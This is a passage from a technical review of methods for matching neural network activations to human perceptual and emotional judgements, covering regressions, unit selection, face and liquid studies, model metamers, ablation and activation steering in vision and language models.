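Suppose a dog and a cat both score (2, 0) on the dimensions "animal" and "metal", and a hammer scores (0, 2). The dot product of the dog's and cat's scores is 4, and the dot product of either one's scores with the hammer's is 0, so the model predicts that people will pick the hammer as the odd one out about 96% of the time.

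Rotating these scores by 45 degrees wouldn't change the products, so the choices alone can't determine the dimensions, just as predictions alone can't determine PLS components. The model therefore adds the constraints that scores can't be negative and that most should be zero. The rotated hammer would score (−1.4, 1.4), which the first constraint rules out. Without negative scores, dimensions also can't cancel each other the way unit B cancelled the darkness in unit A. The constraints are still the researchers' choice, but they have a psychological rationale, since people tend to describe an object by the few properties it has.

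Dimensions like these can also connect activations with judgements. In one project, researchers took 49 dimensions learned from 1.46 million odd-one-out choices and fitted ridge regressions to predict each dimension from a network's activations. They then used the predicted scores to calculate how similar two images should seem. When they combined eight networks, the calculated similarities correlated at up to 0.898 with separately collected judgements of images not used in the fitting. Adding people's own ratings of the 49 dimensions made no significant difference. The activations therefore contain most of the information about these dimensions that the task requires.

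The method did much worse when all the images were of one kind, such as furniture, where the best correlation was 0.541. The 49 dimensions come from comparisons between very different objects, so they may be good at separating a chair from a dog but not one chair from another. A single dimension for fear could likewise separate snakes from teacups without showing which of two snakes people find more frightening.

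### The same task for a network and for people

In these regressions, the dimensions come from people and the network only predicts them. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) instead derived dimensions from VGG16 in the same way as from people. For 20 million sets of three images, they used VGG16's activations to calculate which image was the odd one out. They then fitted the same kind of model to these choices and to people's choices, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

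Two experts judged whether each dimension was mainly about meaning (such as "food-related"), mainly about appearance (such as "round"), or mixed, without knowing whether it came from the humans or the network. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while the network had far more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same tendency. The task may exaggerate the difference, since people comparing a dog, a cat and a hammer are likely to think about what the objects are.

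The similarities between objects in VGG16 correlated with those in people at 0.55, and the best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80. But even closely matched dimensions differed in what they included. On a dimension that seemed to represent animals, some animals scored high in the human version and very low in the network's. The network's version also gave high scores to cages and mesh, which presumably appear in many photographs of animals.

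This mismatch matters for naming components because the usual checks had missed it. Mahner and colleagues had looked at the highest-scoring images, made heatmaps of the relevant parts of each picture, generated new images that maximised a dimension, and altered colours, shapes and backgrounds. The results largely supported the names. They found the mismatch only when they looked for images that scored high in one system and low in the other. A fear component could likewise pass these checks even if an empty cage scored high on it.

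Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to find which ones each choice depended on. In a sizable fraction of cases, the network and people made the same choice using quite different dimensions. This supports the sceptical view of prediction more directly than a tied score does, because it identifies particular judgements on which the two agree for different reasons.

### Emotion dimensions in multimodal models

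*Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the odd-one-out method to emotion, using 2,180 of Cowen and Keltner's emotional video clips. A multimodal model, Qwen2-VL, compared the videos, and a language model, Llama 3.1, compared written descriptions of them. The researchers fitted 30 dimensions to millions of choices from each model. These dimensions come from the models' answers to prompts, so unlike PLS components, they are not derived from internal activations.

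Some of the dimensions look easy to name. Both models had one for adoration, with high scores for cute animals, and one for triumph. Others mixed a category of emotion with a broader quality. In the language model, for example, one dimension for car crashes was associated with both horror and a low rating for "upswing". The researchers counted 15 such mixed dimensions in the language model and 13 in the multimodal model.

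Du and colleagues describe the vast majority of the dimensions as highly interpretable, but they counted a dimension as interpretable if it correlated above 0.1 with any of 48 human ratings, which is a very low threshold. With 2,180 videos, a correlation of 0.1 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the dimension and the rating share only 1% of their variance. A "fear" dimension could therefore meet this threshold and have almost nothing to do with fear.

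The human comparison is also less direct than in Mahner and colleagues' study, because Du and colleagues simulated human choices from existing ratings of the videos instead of having people do the odd-one-out task. When they used the ratings of 34 emotion categories, 28 of the 30 resulting dimensions correlated above 0.95 with a single category. This mostly shows that the method can recover the labels it was given. The paper's main claim is that the multimodal model's dimensions matched brain activity better than human ratings did.

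### Selecting units instead of naming components

Another approach is to keep the units separate and find which ones matter for the match with people. Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues (2023), in *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, did this with the six sets of 120 images from the reweighting study described earlier. They removed each of VGG19's 4,096 units in turn and ranked the units by how much their removal worsened predictions of human similarity ratings. They then kept the number of top-ranked units that gave the best match, and tested this selection on images they had left out.

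| Images | R², all units | R², reweighted | R², selected units | Average number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 807 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 647 |
| Fruits | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 563 |
| Furniture | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 557 |
| Various | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 830 |
| Vegetables | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 605 |

Selection beat reweighting on every set, and reweighting the selected units afterwards made the predictions worse. Tarigopula and colleagues take this to mean that the network already weights the relevant features about right, but irrelevant features dilute them. With only the selected units, VGG19 still named 56 to 66% of photographs correctly, compared with about 73% normally and at most 9% after reweighting with ridge regression. This favours selection for anyone interested in mechanism, because the units that match people's judgements are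 also ones the network can use to recognise objects.

A selected unit can't get a negative weight, so it can't be there just to cancel another unit's response to darkness. But the selection isn't unique, since a different procedure predicted the animal ratings almost equally well with about 400 units instead of 800. Removing units one at a time can also overlook duplicates. If two units both respond to fur, removing either one changes little, so both may look unimportant.

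Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, applied the same idea to the 512 feature maps in VGG16's last convolutional layer. A feature map is the grid of activations that one filter produces as it slides across the picture, so it keeps track of where in the picture something appears. The importance of map $k$ is

$$\text{AIS}_k=\rho_{\text{all}}-\rho_{\text{without }k}$$

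where $\rho$ is the correlation between the network's similarities and people's. They ran the analysis on the same six image sets, with two versions of VGG16 trained on different photographs. In all 12 cases, the selected maps predicted held-out judgements better than the full set did. However, they held out pairs rather than whole images, which is the easier of the two tests in the reweighting study.

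Which maps were important depended heavily on what people were comparing. Importance scores for fruits correlated with those for vegetables at 0.48 in one version of the network and 0.67 in the other, but most other pairs of image sets had correlations between −0.2 and 0.2. So a map that matters for comparing animals may be irrelevant to comparing furniture, and a name based on one set of images might not fit another.

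Truong and colleagues also combined the important maps into heatmaps that show which parts of a picture matter most for the comparison. For one truck, the heatmap highlighted the wheels rather than a colourful banner of peppers on its side. This is plausible because wheels help to distinguish trucks from trains and motorcycles. But the two versions of the network didn't always highlight the same places, and the median correlation between their heatmaps was 0.80 for animals and only 0.56 for vegetables. Outside the animal set, the heatmaps for around 10% of images had a correlation below 0.2, although the two versions predicted people's judgements about equally well.

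## Whether the match survives controlled and unfamiliar stimuli

When people rate ordinary photographs, researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether they responded to a snake's shape or to its scales. Generating the stimuli helps, because researchers then know exactly what varies between them. They can also test a fitted regression on images unlike those used to fit it, in which features that usually occur together may appear separately.

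### Rating likeness to four colleagues

Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, used computer-generated faces as stimuli that were both controlled and unfamiliar. Their generator, built from scans of 357 people, represents a face by its shape (the positions of 4,735 points on its surface) and its texture, which includes skin colouring. Choosing shape and texture at random produces as many new faces as the researchers need.

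The fourteen participants had all worked at the same institute in Glasgow for at least six months and knew the same four colleagues. On each trial, they looked at six random faces, picked the one most like their memory of a given colleague, and rated the likeness from 1 to 6. Each participant did 1,800 trials for each colleague, or 7,200 in all. The random faces matched the colleague's sex, age and ethnicity and all faced forward, so participants had to judge likeness by individual details.

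That is far more data per person than the 225 ratings each participant gave for OASIS. Daube et al. could therefore fit a separate regression for each pair of participant and colleague instead of predicting mean ratings.

Five networks were trained on more than three million generated faces. They had the same encoder, the part that turns a picture into activations, but different training goals.

| Network | Training goal |
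|---|---|
| Triplet network | Give similar activations to pictures of the same person and different ones to pictures of different people |
| Identity classifier | Pick out which of 2,004 people a picture shows |
| Multi-task classifier | Identify the person and six other properties, such as age and viewing angle |
| Autoencoder | Compress the picture and then reconstruct it |
| View-invariant autoencoder | Reconstruct the face as seen from the front, whatever angle the picture shows |

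The researchers used ridge regression to predict the likeness ratings from 64 activations in the triplet network and 512 in each of the others. They tested each regression on blocks of 200 consecutive trials held out from fitting. For comparison, they fitted the same regression to the generator's shape values, to its texture values, and to 512 principal components of the pixels.

The view-invariant autoencoder predicted the ratings best, with the ordinary autoencoder close behind. Both did about as well as the exact shape values, and the other three networks did clearly worse. Texture values couldn't predict the ratings. The pixel components, which involve no trained network, came close to the autoencoders. These results alone would have been another near-tie between very different models.

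### Agreeing for the same reason

Daube and colleagues call a feature "functional" if it influences what a person or network does. They argue that researchers should establish that both rely on the same functional features before comparing how each processes them. This shared reliance, called functional feature equivalence, is a stricter requirement than accurate prediction.

To test it, the researchers measured redundancy, which is the information about a person's ratings that two sets of predictions share. Suppose a person's ratings have four equally likely levels, one for each combination of wide or narrow jaw and light or dark skin. Knowing the level takes two bits of information. Predictions that follow only the jaw supply one bit, as do predictions that follow only skin tone. These two sets are equally accurate but share no information. If both sets followed the jaw, they would supply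 the same bit.

In this simple case, the redundancy between shape-based predictions $S$ and network-based predictions $N$ of the ratings $Y$ is

$$R=I(S;Y)+I(N;Y)-I(S,N;Y)$$

where $I$ is the number of bits that the predictions supply about the ratings. This gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when the network follows skin tone and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when it follows the jaw. With real ratings, some information may be available only from the two sets of predictions together, which would distort the subtraction. Daube and colleagues therefore used a measure that counts this part separately.

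The better a network predicted the ratings, the more redundancy it had with the shape values. Adding the shape values to either autoencoder's activations didn't improve the predictions, so the activations already held the shape information needed to predict the ratings. But the pixel components also had high redundancy with shape, so this test couldn't rule them out.

The next test, reverse correlation, works backwards from the ratings to the face a person seems to have in mind. For each coordinate $s$ of each point on the face, the researchers regressed its position on the ratings $r$ of the chosen faces:

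$$s=b_0+b_1 r$$

If a point on the jaw is on average 0.3 millimetres further out for each extra rating point, its slope $b_1$ is 0.3. Multiplying every slope by the same number and adding each point's intercept $b_0$ gives a complete face. For each participant, the researchers used the number that produced the strongest likeness. They then did the same with the choices and ratings predicted from each network to get a second set of faces to compare with the first.

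The faces from the view-invariant autoencoder were closest to people's. All five networks had smaller errors than the pixel components, but only the two autoencoders also had a higher correlation with people's faces. Some resemblance was inevitable because the researchers had fitted the regressions to the same people's ratings. But they did this for every model, so it doesn't explain why some did better than others.

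### Turning the head

In the last test, 12 other people who knew the colleagues tried to recognise them in new pictures. Some pictures varied the strength of features that had mattered for recognition, and others varied features that hadn't. Each face appeared from the front, turned 30 degrees to either side, aged to 80, and changed to the opposite sex. The regressions kept the weights they had learned from frontal faces. The model's answer was the colleague with the highest predicted rating.

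The pixel components failed when the head turned, which makes sense because turning a head changes most of the pixels but not who the person is. Among the models that work from pictures, the view-invariant autoencoder came closest to people's accuracy in four of the five conditions. It was only slightly better than the ordinary autoencoder for frontal faces but clearly better for turned ones. For aged faces, the pixel components did slightly better than either autoencoder. The exact shape values did best on turned heads, but they are the same whichever way a head is facing, so a model that uses them doesn't have to infer shape from a picture.

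The turned views were new only to the regressions, because the networks' training pictures had included turned heads and the four colleagues themselves. The pixel components also came from pictures taken at several angles, so a lack of turned faces can't explain their failure. The view-invariant autoencoder was trained to undo the turn, which partly explains its success with turned heads. People could also answer "other", while the models had to choose one of the four colleagues.

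Even so, the study's controlled faces rule out explanations that a correlation between predicted and actual ratings would leave open. The generator varied shape and texture separately, and the rated faces all had the same viewpoint and lighting, so a link between shape and ratings can't be a side effect of texture or lighting, as it could be in ordinary photographs. The redundancy results also show that the network-based predictions used this shape information on the same trials as the people did. They don't show that people extract shape by the same steps as an autoencoder, which Daube and colleagues leave for later work. The result also covers only features that the generator can vary.

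### Faces chosen to make networks disagree

A newer study gives reason to doubt that autoencoders are generally the best model of how people perceive faces. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, asked 864 people to order pairs of faces by how different the faces in each pair looked. They compared six VGG16 networks that differed in their training goals and training images. They fitted no weights to the activations and chose each network's layer using other participants' judgements.

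No network did significantly better than any other on randomly chosen frontal faces from a generator. Guo and colleagues then searched by computer for "controversial" pairs of faces, on which the networks' predictions differed as much as possible. On these pairs, an autoencoder and an identity classifier, both trained on generated faces, did significantly worse than the other four networks. The same kinds of network did better when trained on photographs, even though the test faces were generated.

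The best network also depended on the test faces. For controversial pairs of turned heads, the best two were an autoencoder trained on photographs and a network trained to infer the generator's settings from a picture. For randomly chosen photorealistic faces, an identity classifier trained on photographs did best. In the experiment with frontal faces, every network stayed below the noise ceiling, and the gap was wider for controversial pairs than for random ones.

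The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Daube and colleagues had people compare faces with someone they remembered, and their regression could give each activation its own weight. Guo and colleagues measured differences between activations without fitting weights. An autoencoder could contain the right shape information in proportions that don't match people's judgements, and a fitted regression would correct this. Daube and colleagues report that their attempts to predict the ratings without fitting weights failed, which fits this explanation.

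### First impressions on new sets of photographs

A regression that works on one collection of photographs may not work on another. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, tested this with ratings of strangers' faces on traits such as trustworthiness and dominance. They fitted ridge regressions to mean ratings of 183 studio portraits with neutral expressions, then tested them on four other collections with different raters. One contained 504 everyday photographs from Facebook that varied in expression, angle and lighting. All the faces were white.

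The researchers compared three sets of predictors: 128 activations from a face-identification network, 26 principal components of an object-recognition network's activations, and 30 measurements such as eye size and nose width. Across ratings and collections, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.55 for the identification network, 0.43 for the object-recognition network and 0.38 for the measurements. With ordinary regression, the identification network's average dropped to 0.24, because many of its activations vary together.

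The identification network's predictions were significant in every case except the ratings of dominance for the everyday photographs. Keles and colleagues don't explain that failure, but they suggest that happiness was hard to predict because a network trained to identify people captures the permanent structure of a face better than its expression. The same explanation could apply to dominance, since a person may look much less dominant when smiling.

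The object-recognition network had a different weakness. On one set of new studio portraits, it explained almost the same variance in the ratings as the identification network. But when the researchers removed the colour, cut out the hair or evened out the brightness, the object-recognition network's average correlation fell by 0.28, while the identification network's fell by only 0.05. The regression on the object-recognition network had evidently relied on properties of the image that had little effect on the other regression.

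Keles and colleagues expected these changes to have little effect on people, so they compared the new predictions with ratings of the original portraits. This seems reasonable for colour and brightness, but less so for hair, which could easily affect how feminine or attractive someone looks. If people's ratings would have changed too, some of the drop isn't prediction error.

A regression can also transfer to new faces but predict the wrong judgement. The regression fitted to trustworthiness ratings was better at predicting how feminine or criminal new faces looked than how trustworthy they looked. People's impressions of a face are strongly related, so a regression can predict trustworthiness ratings well by using features that matter more for another impression. A "fear" component that might equally well be about disgust presents the same difficulty.

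### Right and wrong about liquids

Most ratings have no correct answer, but ratings of viscosity (how thick or runny a liquid is) do, so researchers can separate people's mistakes from their successes. Van Assen, Nishida and Fleming (2020), in *Visual perception of liquids*, trained a network to report true viscosity on a 16-step scale, using 100,000 short simulations of liquids being poured, stirred or splashed. Sixteen people rated 800 similar clips that were not in the training set.

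The clips were small and lasted two-thirds of a second, which made the task hard enough for people to make many mistakes. True viscosity explained 68% of the variance in people's average ratings and 73% of the variance in the network's answers. The network also did well and badly on some of the same scenes as people. It typically missed the average rating by 1.50 steps, a smaller error than that of all but one of the individual raters. The error rose to 2.05 steps for a type of scene that was missing from its training.

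The network reproduces some of people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. Its answers correlated with the average ratings at 0.88. If they had agreed only because both followed the true viscosity, the correlation would have been about 0.70, the product of their separate correlations with the truth (0.825 and 0.854). A partial correlation removes the part due to the truth. Calculated from the published figures, it is

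$$\frac{0.88-0.825\times0.854}{\sqrt{(1-0.68)(1-0.73)}}\approx 0.60$$

When people rated a liquid as thicker than it really was, the network tended to do so too. Van Assen and colleagues report the same pattern, though after this adjustment the networks agreed with the average rating somewhat less than individual people did.

Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of similar processing than shared successes, as the commentary on judgements of gloss argued. But these mistakes were not a fully independent test. Although the researchers trained the network on true viscosities, they chose its learning rate, filter sizes and other settings to minimise its error in predicting human ratings of the same 800 clips. They also trained 100 copies and reported the one that matched people best. The average copy had an error of 1.70 steps, so picking the best made only a modest difference. The effect of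 tuning the settings is harder to judge, because the study has no separate human ratings on which to test the network.

More training made the network better at estimating viscosity but worse at predicting people's ratings, which it matched most closely after about 30 passes through the training clips. This may be because the network first learns the obvious cues people use and later picks up subtle ones they don't notice, or it could be a side effect of training only on simulations. Either way, the decline is another problem for the argument from the training task.

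The same study shows that even when a network's errors match people's, its internal arrangement of the clips may not. The researchers replaced the network's last large layer of 4,096 units with one of just 15 and retrained it. The two versions predicted people's ratings almost equally well. But the large layer grouped clips by type of scene, with a separate scale of viscosity for each, while the small layer arranged nearly all the clips along a single scale. Comparing the networks' answers with people's ratings can't show which arrangement is more like the one people use.

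### Abstract patterns and monkey neurons

The most direct evidence that regressions fitted to natural images can fail on other kinds of images comes from brain recordings rather than ratings. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) used recordings from V4, a middle stage of visual processing, in three macaques that had viewed pictures of objects on natural backgrounds and abstract computer-generated patterns. They used principal component regression to predict the recordings from 38 networks, fitting the regressions to some of the object pictures and testing them on the remaining object pictures and on the patterns.

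For one widely used network, ResNet50, the predictions for new object pictures correlated above 0.6 with the responses at 85% of the recording sites. For the patterns, the correlation exceeded 0.6 at only 38% of sites and was below 0.4 at 40%. When the researchers fitted the regression to the patterns instead, it predicted other patterns better but hardly worked for the object pictures. The activations therefore contained useful information about both kinds of image, but the regression needed different weights for each. If the regression had found the features that the neurons respond to, one set of weights should have been enough.

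Networks can also look more alike than they are when tested only on familiar images. The networks' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on the object pictures and from 0.35 to 0.61 on the patterns. Models with almost the same score for a recording site could still make quite different predictions for individual images. Ren and Bashivan found no significant relation between the scores and how well each network recognised objects in sketches and other unusual pictures. A network that is better at recognising objects in such pictures is therefore not necessarily a better model of these neurons.

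A researcher could run a similar test on human ratings by fitting a regression to the 900 OASIS photographs and using it to predict how pleasant people find drawings or abstract patterns. The researcher couldn't infer the result from the size of the drop in macaques, though, because V4 neurons and pleasantness ratings may depend on very different features.

### Pictures that only the network recognises

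Model metamers expose differences without requiring researchers to guess in advance what a network ignores. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but has the same effect on a particular system. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for many networks. They recorded the activations a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. Every later stage then responds nearly the same way to both images, so the network gives them the same label.

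If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should be able to recognise its metamers. In the experiment, people sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. They often recognised metamers from the early stages but did little better than guessing on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. The result was similar for networks trained without labels and for networks that recognise spoken words. Changes to training or design made some metamers easier to recognise, but late-stage metamers were still much harder to recognise than natural images for every network tested.

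The problem hadn't shown up on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain responses, where the first five object-recognition networks tested ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th at the time. Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. This suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences that it doesn't have to ignore to recognise objects, and that these vary from network to network.

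The human data in this study are about recognition, but the method is also relevant to ratings. PLS and ridge regression predict ratings from the activations alone, so two images with the same activations in the layer used must get the same predicted rating.

Suppose a regression on VGG16's last hidden layer correctly predicts a rating of 6 for a photograph of a puppy. It will also predict about 6 for a metamer generated to match the photograph's activations in that layer. If the metamer looks like grey noise, people will probably rate it close to neutral, and the prediction will be wrong by about two points on a seven-point scale. No choice of weights can fix this, because the layer does not distinguish the two images.

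Feather and colleagues did not collect such ratings. A failure of this kind would rule out the claim that the network and a person respond to all images in the same way, but it would be weaker evidence against a claim about ordinary photographs. Metamers are unlike anything in the photographs used for fitting, and a network could use the same features as people when it processes real puppies and still produce the same activations for noise. Altered portraits like those of Keles and colleagues are a fairer test of a claim about ordinary photographs.

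## Whether changing the activations changes the judgement

Researchers make a metamer by changing a picture while keeping a layer's activations the same. They can also change the activations directly, with the picture fixed, which can show whether the network's own output depends on the direction that predicts the ratings. Prediction alone can't show this.

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and a regression predicts pleasantness perfectly as 0.6A + 0.8B. The later layers only use 4A − 3B, from which they work out the object's name. A photograph with activations of 3 and 2 then has a predicted rating of 3.4 and a naming signal of 6. To remove the pleasantness direction, a researcher subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

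$$x' = x-(w\cdot x)\,w$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations and $w$ is the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Removing the direction changes the activations to 0.96 and −0.72, which lowers the predicted rating to 0 but leaves the naming signal at 6. Boosting the direction, which language model researchers call steering, means adding a multiple of $w$. Adding 5 times $w$ changes the activations to 6 and 6, which raises the predicted rating to 8.4 and also leaves the naming signal at 6. So this direction predicts the ratings perfectly but does not affect what the network does.

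A change in the predicted rating is not evidence that the judgement changed, because the regression calculates that rating from the activations the researcher altered. The test is informative only if the researcher measures some other output.

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), a study of how a language model trades off pain and pleasure, boosts a direction (steering) to test whether it is sufficient to change a decision, and removes or swaps it to test whether it is necessary. If a network has two routes to the same output, boosting one may change the output a lot while removing it changes very little.

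The activation of −0.72 shows a weakness of both tests. Many units can't output negative numbers, so the later layers would receive values that no photograph could produce. The output might then change just because the network is malfunctioning. Researchers therefore often make changes of the same size in random directions for comparison.

Even a clean result applies only to the network. To find out whether people rely on the same feature, researchers have to change what people see and collect new ratings.

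### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Researchers who study language models have long worried about this. They call a regression or classifier fitted to activations a probe, and two of their methods are particularly relevant.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. A probe may do well at identifying parts of speech, for example, because it has memorised which words are nouns. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can only succeed by memorising. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels (invented numbers), its success would be weak evidence that the activations encode grammar. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. Control tasks don't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds.

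Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests this. They train a linear classifier to detect a property, remove the direction it uses from the activations, and repeat until no linear classifier can detect the property. They then measure how much worse the model has become at predicting missing words. They found that how well a probe could detect a property was a poor predictor of how much removing it affected the model's predictions.

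### Removing emotion-selective units

The most relevant removal study in vision is *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, which used VGG16. The study sorted 1,027 photographs from IAPS and 1,110 from NAPS, a similar collection, into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, mainly by mean valence rating. It converted all the pictures to greyscale so that colour couldn't explain the results.

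The researchers then measured how selective each feature map was for each emotion. They took the map's average activation for pictures in that category, subtracted its average for the other two, and divided by the typical spread within categories. A map that averages 5 for pleasant pictures and 3 for the others, with a spread of 2, has a selectivity of 1 for pleasant. They dropped the least selective 20% of maps in each collection and, of the rest, kept those that were most selective for the same emotion in both.

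VGG16 has no output for pleasantness, so the researchers replaced its last layer, which classifies objects, with two new units. They trained these to separate one emotion from the other two, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Then they either set the selective maps in one layer to zero or multiplied their activations. The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of target pictures that the network labels as targets) and precision (the share of pictures labelled as targets that really are targets).

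| Pictures | Emotion | Unchanged | Boosted | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| IAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| IAPS | Unpleasant | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| NAPS | Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| NAPS | Neutral | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| NAPS | Unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Removing the same number of random maps made almost no difference, and boosting random maps either helped slightly or did harm. The selective maps had stronger effects in deeper layers. But the table shows the largest change in any layer, and the researchers chose the best boosting strength for each layer, so the typical effect is smaller.

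The lowest score, 0.13, is odd. About a third of the IAPS pictures were unpleasant, so calling every picture unpleasant would score about 0.50. A score of 0.13 suggests that the network had nearly stopped labelling pictures unpleasant. This could happen because the new units received too little input after the removal, even if the remaining maps still contained enough information to identify unpleasant pictures. Retraining the new units after the removal would show whether that information was gone.

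The bigger problem for the question of mechanism is that the researchers added the emotion output themselves. They trained it to recognise emotions from VGG16's activations, so it isn't very surprising that it depended on the maps that vary most with emotion. The study doesn't show that these maps matter for naming objects, VGG16's original task. Some of the maps may also be detectors for objects such as snakes or wounds. In a preliminary analysis, the maps responded more strongly to emotion category than to object category, but there were few pictures of each kind of object. The researchers describe the relevance to the brain as speculative.

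### People rate pictures made to drive a layer

Researchers can't set units in a person's visual system to zero, but they can make pictures that strongly activate part of a network and ask people how the pictures make them feel. Marczak-Czajka, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) did this in *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli*, using an Inception network trained to recognise objects. They counted 144 layers and sub-layers in it.

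Each picture started as grey with random noise. A program repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase the total activation of one layer, until the picture stopped changing. The results are swirling, dream-like patterns with no recognisable subject. The researchers made five pictures per layer, or 720 in all, and recruited 150 people online. Each person rated one picture from each of 48 layers for valence and arousal, using sliders from 0 to 100, which gave about 50 ratings per layer and ten per picture.

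People rated the pictures for some layers significantly above or below the neutral point of 50. For example, they rated pictures for the first convolutional layer as more arousing than neutral and those for one of the last modules as less pleasant. The ratings showed no clear trend with depth. With 144 layers and two scales, though, about 14 of the 288 comparisons would reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. Ratings also differed between certain types of layer, such as pooling layers, whose pictures were more arousing than those for some convolutional layers. The researchers present these groups as examples, so it is hard to know how many other groupings would have shown no difference.

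Simple properties of the pictures account for part of the arousal result. The researchers predicted each layer's average ratings from hue, saturation, brightness, how much the file could be compressed, and two measures of visual clutter. Together these explained 37% of the variance in arousal. The regression for valence wasn't significant, and the paper reports that it explained 3.3% of the variance. Only the valence figure seems to be corrected for the number of predictors. Without that correction, it would be about 7.4%.

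The separate coefficients are hard to interpret. Hue has a negative coefficient for arousal, although its correlation with arousal is slightly positive (0.12). This is probably because hue, saturation and brightness correlate with each other at about 0.99 in these pictures, so a change in one coefficient can be offset by changes in the others with little effect on the predictions. The same problem can give irrelevant units large weights.

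The study is rare in testing people, but its pictures maximise a layer's total activation rather than activation along a direction that predicts ratings. Maximising one layer's activation also changes the activations in all the others. A more direct test of a regression would be whether people find pictures more pleasant when they are made to raise its predicted pleasantness. Jang and Kragel made pictures to activate their amygdala model, but tested them only on models.

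### Political position in language models

Steering is easier to study in language models because their output is text that people can judge. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer produces a list of activations, and adding a direction to that list changes the text that follows.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied three fairly small models, including Llama-2-7b-chat. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 American politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and recorded the activations of its attention heads. An attention head is a group of units that brings in information from earlier tokens, and Llama-2-7b-chat has 1,024 of them. For each head, the researchers fitted a ridge regression to predict the politicians'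 DW-NOMINATE scores from the head's activations. These scores run from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) and are estimated from voting records, so this step uses no human ratings.

The best single head in each model predicted the scores of held-out politicians with a rank correlation of about 0.85. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15, roughly what choosing the best of 1,024 heads would give by chance. Shuffling is a weaker check than a control task, because each politician appears only once and there is nothing to memorise.

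The correlation of 0.85 might reflect little more than who is a Republican, which the models could have learned from almost any news story. If two parties of equal size don't overlap on the scale, knowing only each politician's party gives a rank correlation of 0.87.

The next result is harder to explain in this way. The researchers asked the models for statements by 400 news outlets and applied the same weights, which had been fitted to votes, without refitting them. Averaged over the 32 best heads, the predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with Ad Fontes Media's ratings of the outlets. These are human ratings, based on individual articles judged by panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts.

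To steer the models, Kim and colleagues added the fitted weights to the most predictive heads while the models wrote about nine issues, such as abortion and gun control. They multiplied the weights by a strength between −30 and 30, because the text often became incoherent outside that range. Ten people of mixed political views rated a sample of the 1,134 essays on a seven-point scale. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed closely with their average, so the researchers used it to rate all the essays.

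Stronger steering to the right produced more conservative essays. When the researchers steered at least 64 heads, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 for Llama and just under 0.4 for the other two models. Steering the early and middle layers changed the slant, while steering the later ones had almost no effect. For some issues, steering to the left also made the essays much longer, so the direction can affect length as well as political position.

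This is good evidence that these models' output depends on the direction. It isn't evidence about how people form political judgements, because the people in the study judged the finished essays.

### Valence and arousal in language models

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closest to the original problem of predicting ratings of pleasantness. They used short texts that people had labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion, they subtracted the model's average activations for neutral texts from its average for texts with that emotion. They reduced these 27 differences to a few principal components and used ridge regression to find directions for valence and arousal.

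The targets were the model's own ratings of the emotion words. Using people's ratings instead gave very similar directions for valence and somewhat less similar ones for arousal. For valence, the regression's predictions correlated with the 27 targets at 0.97, but with so few emotions, new items are a better test. Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 English words onto the two directions and compared the results with people's ratings. In the best layer, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, which correspond to about 50% and 5% of the variance.

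They then steered Llama 3.1-8B while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts and scored its responses with automatic tools. On a five-point scale, steering towards positive valence raised the valence score by 0.75, and steering towards negative valence lowered it by 0.73. Steering towards high arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50 and hardly affected valence.

The valence and arousal directions are not fully separate. Steering towards positive valence raised arousal by 0.49, about as much as steering towards arousal did. Sun and colleagues point out that people also tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant language as more arousing, which is a reasonable explanation. But if so, an effect on arousal doesn't show that a direction is specific to arousal.

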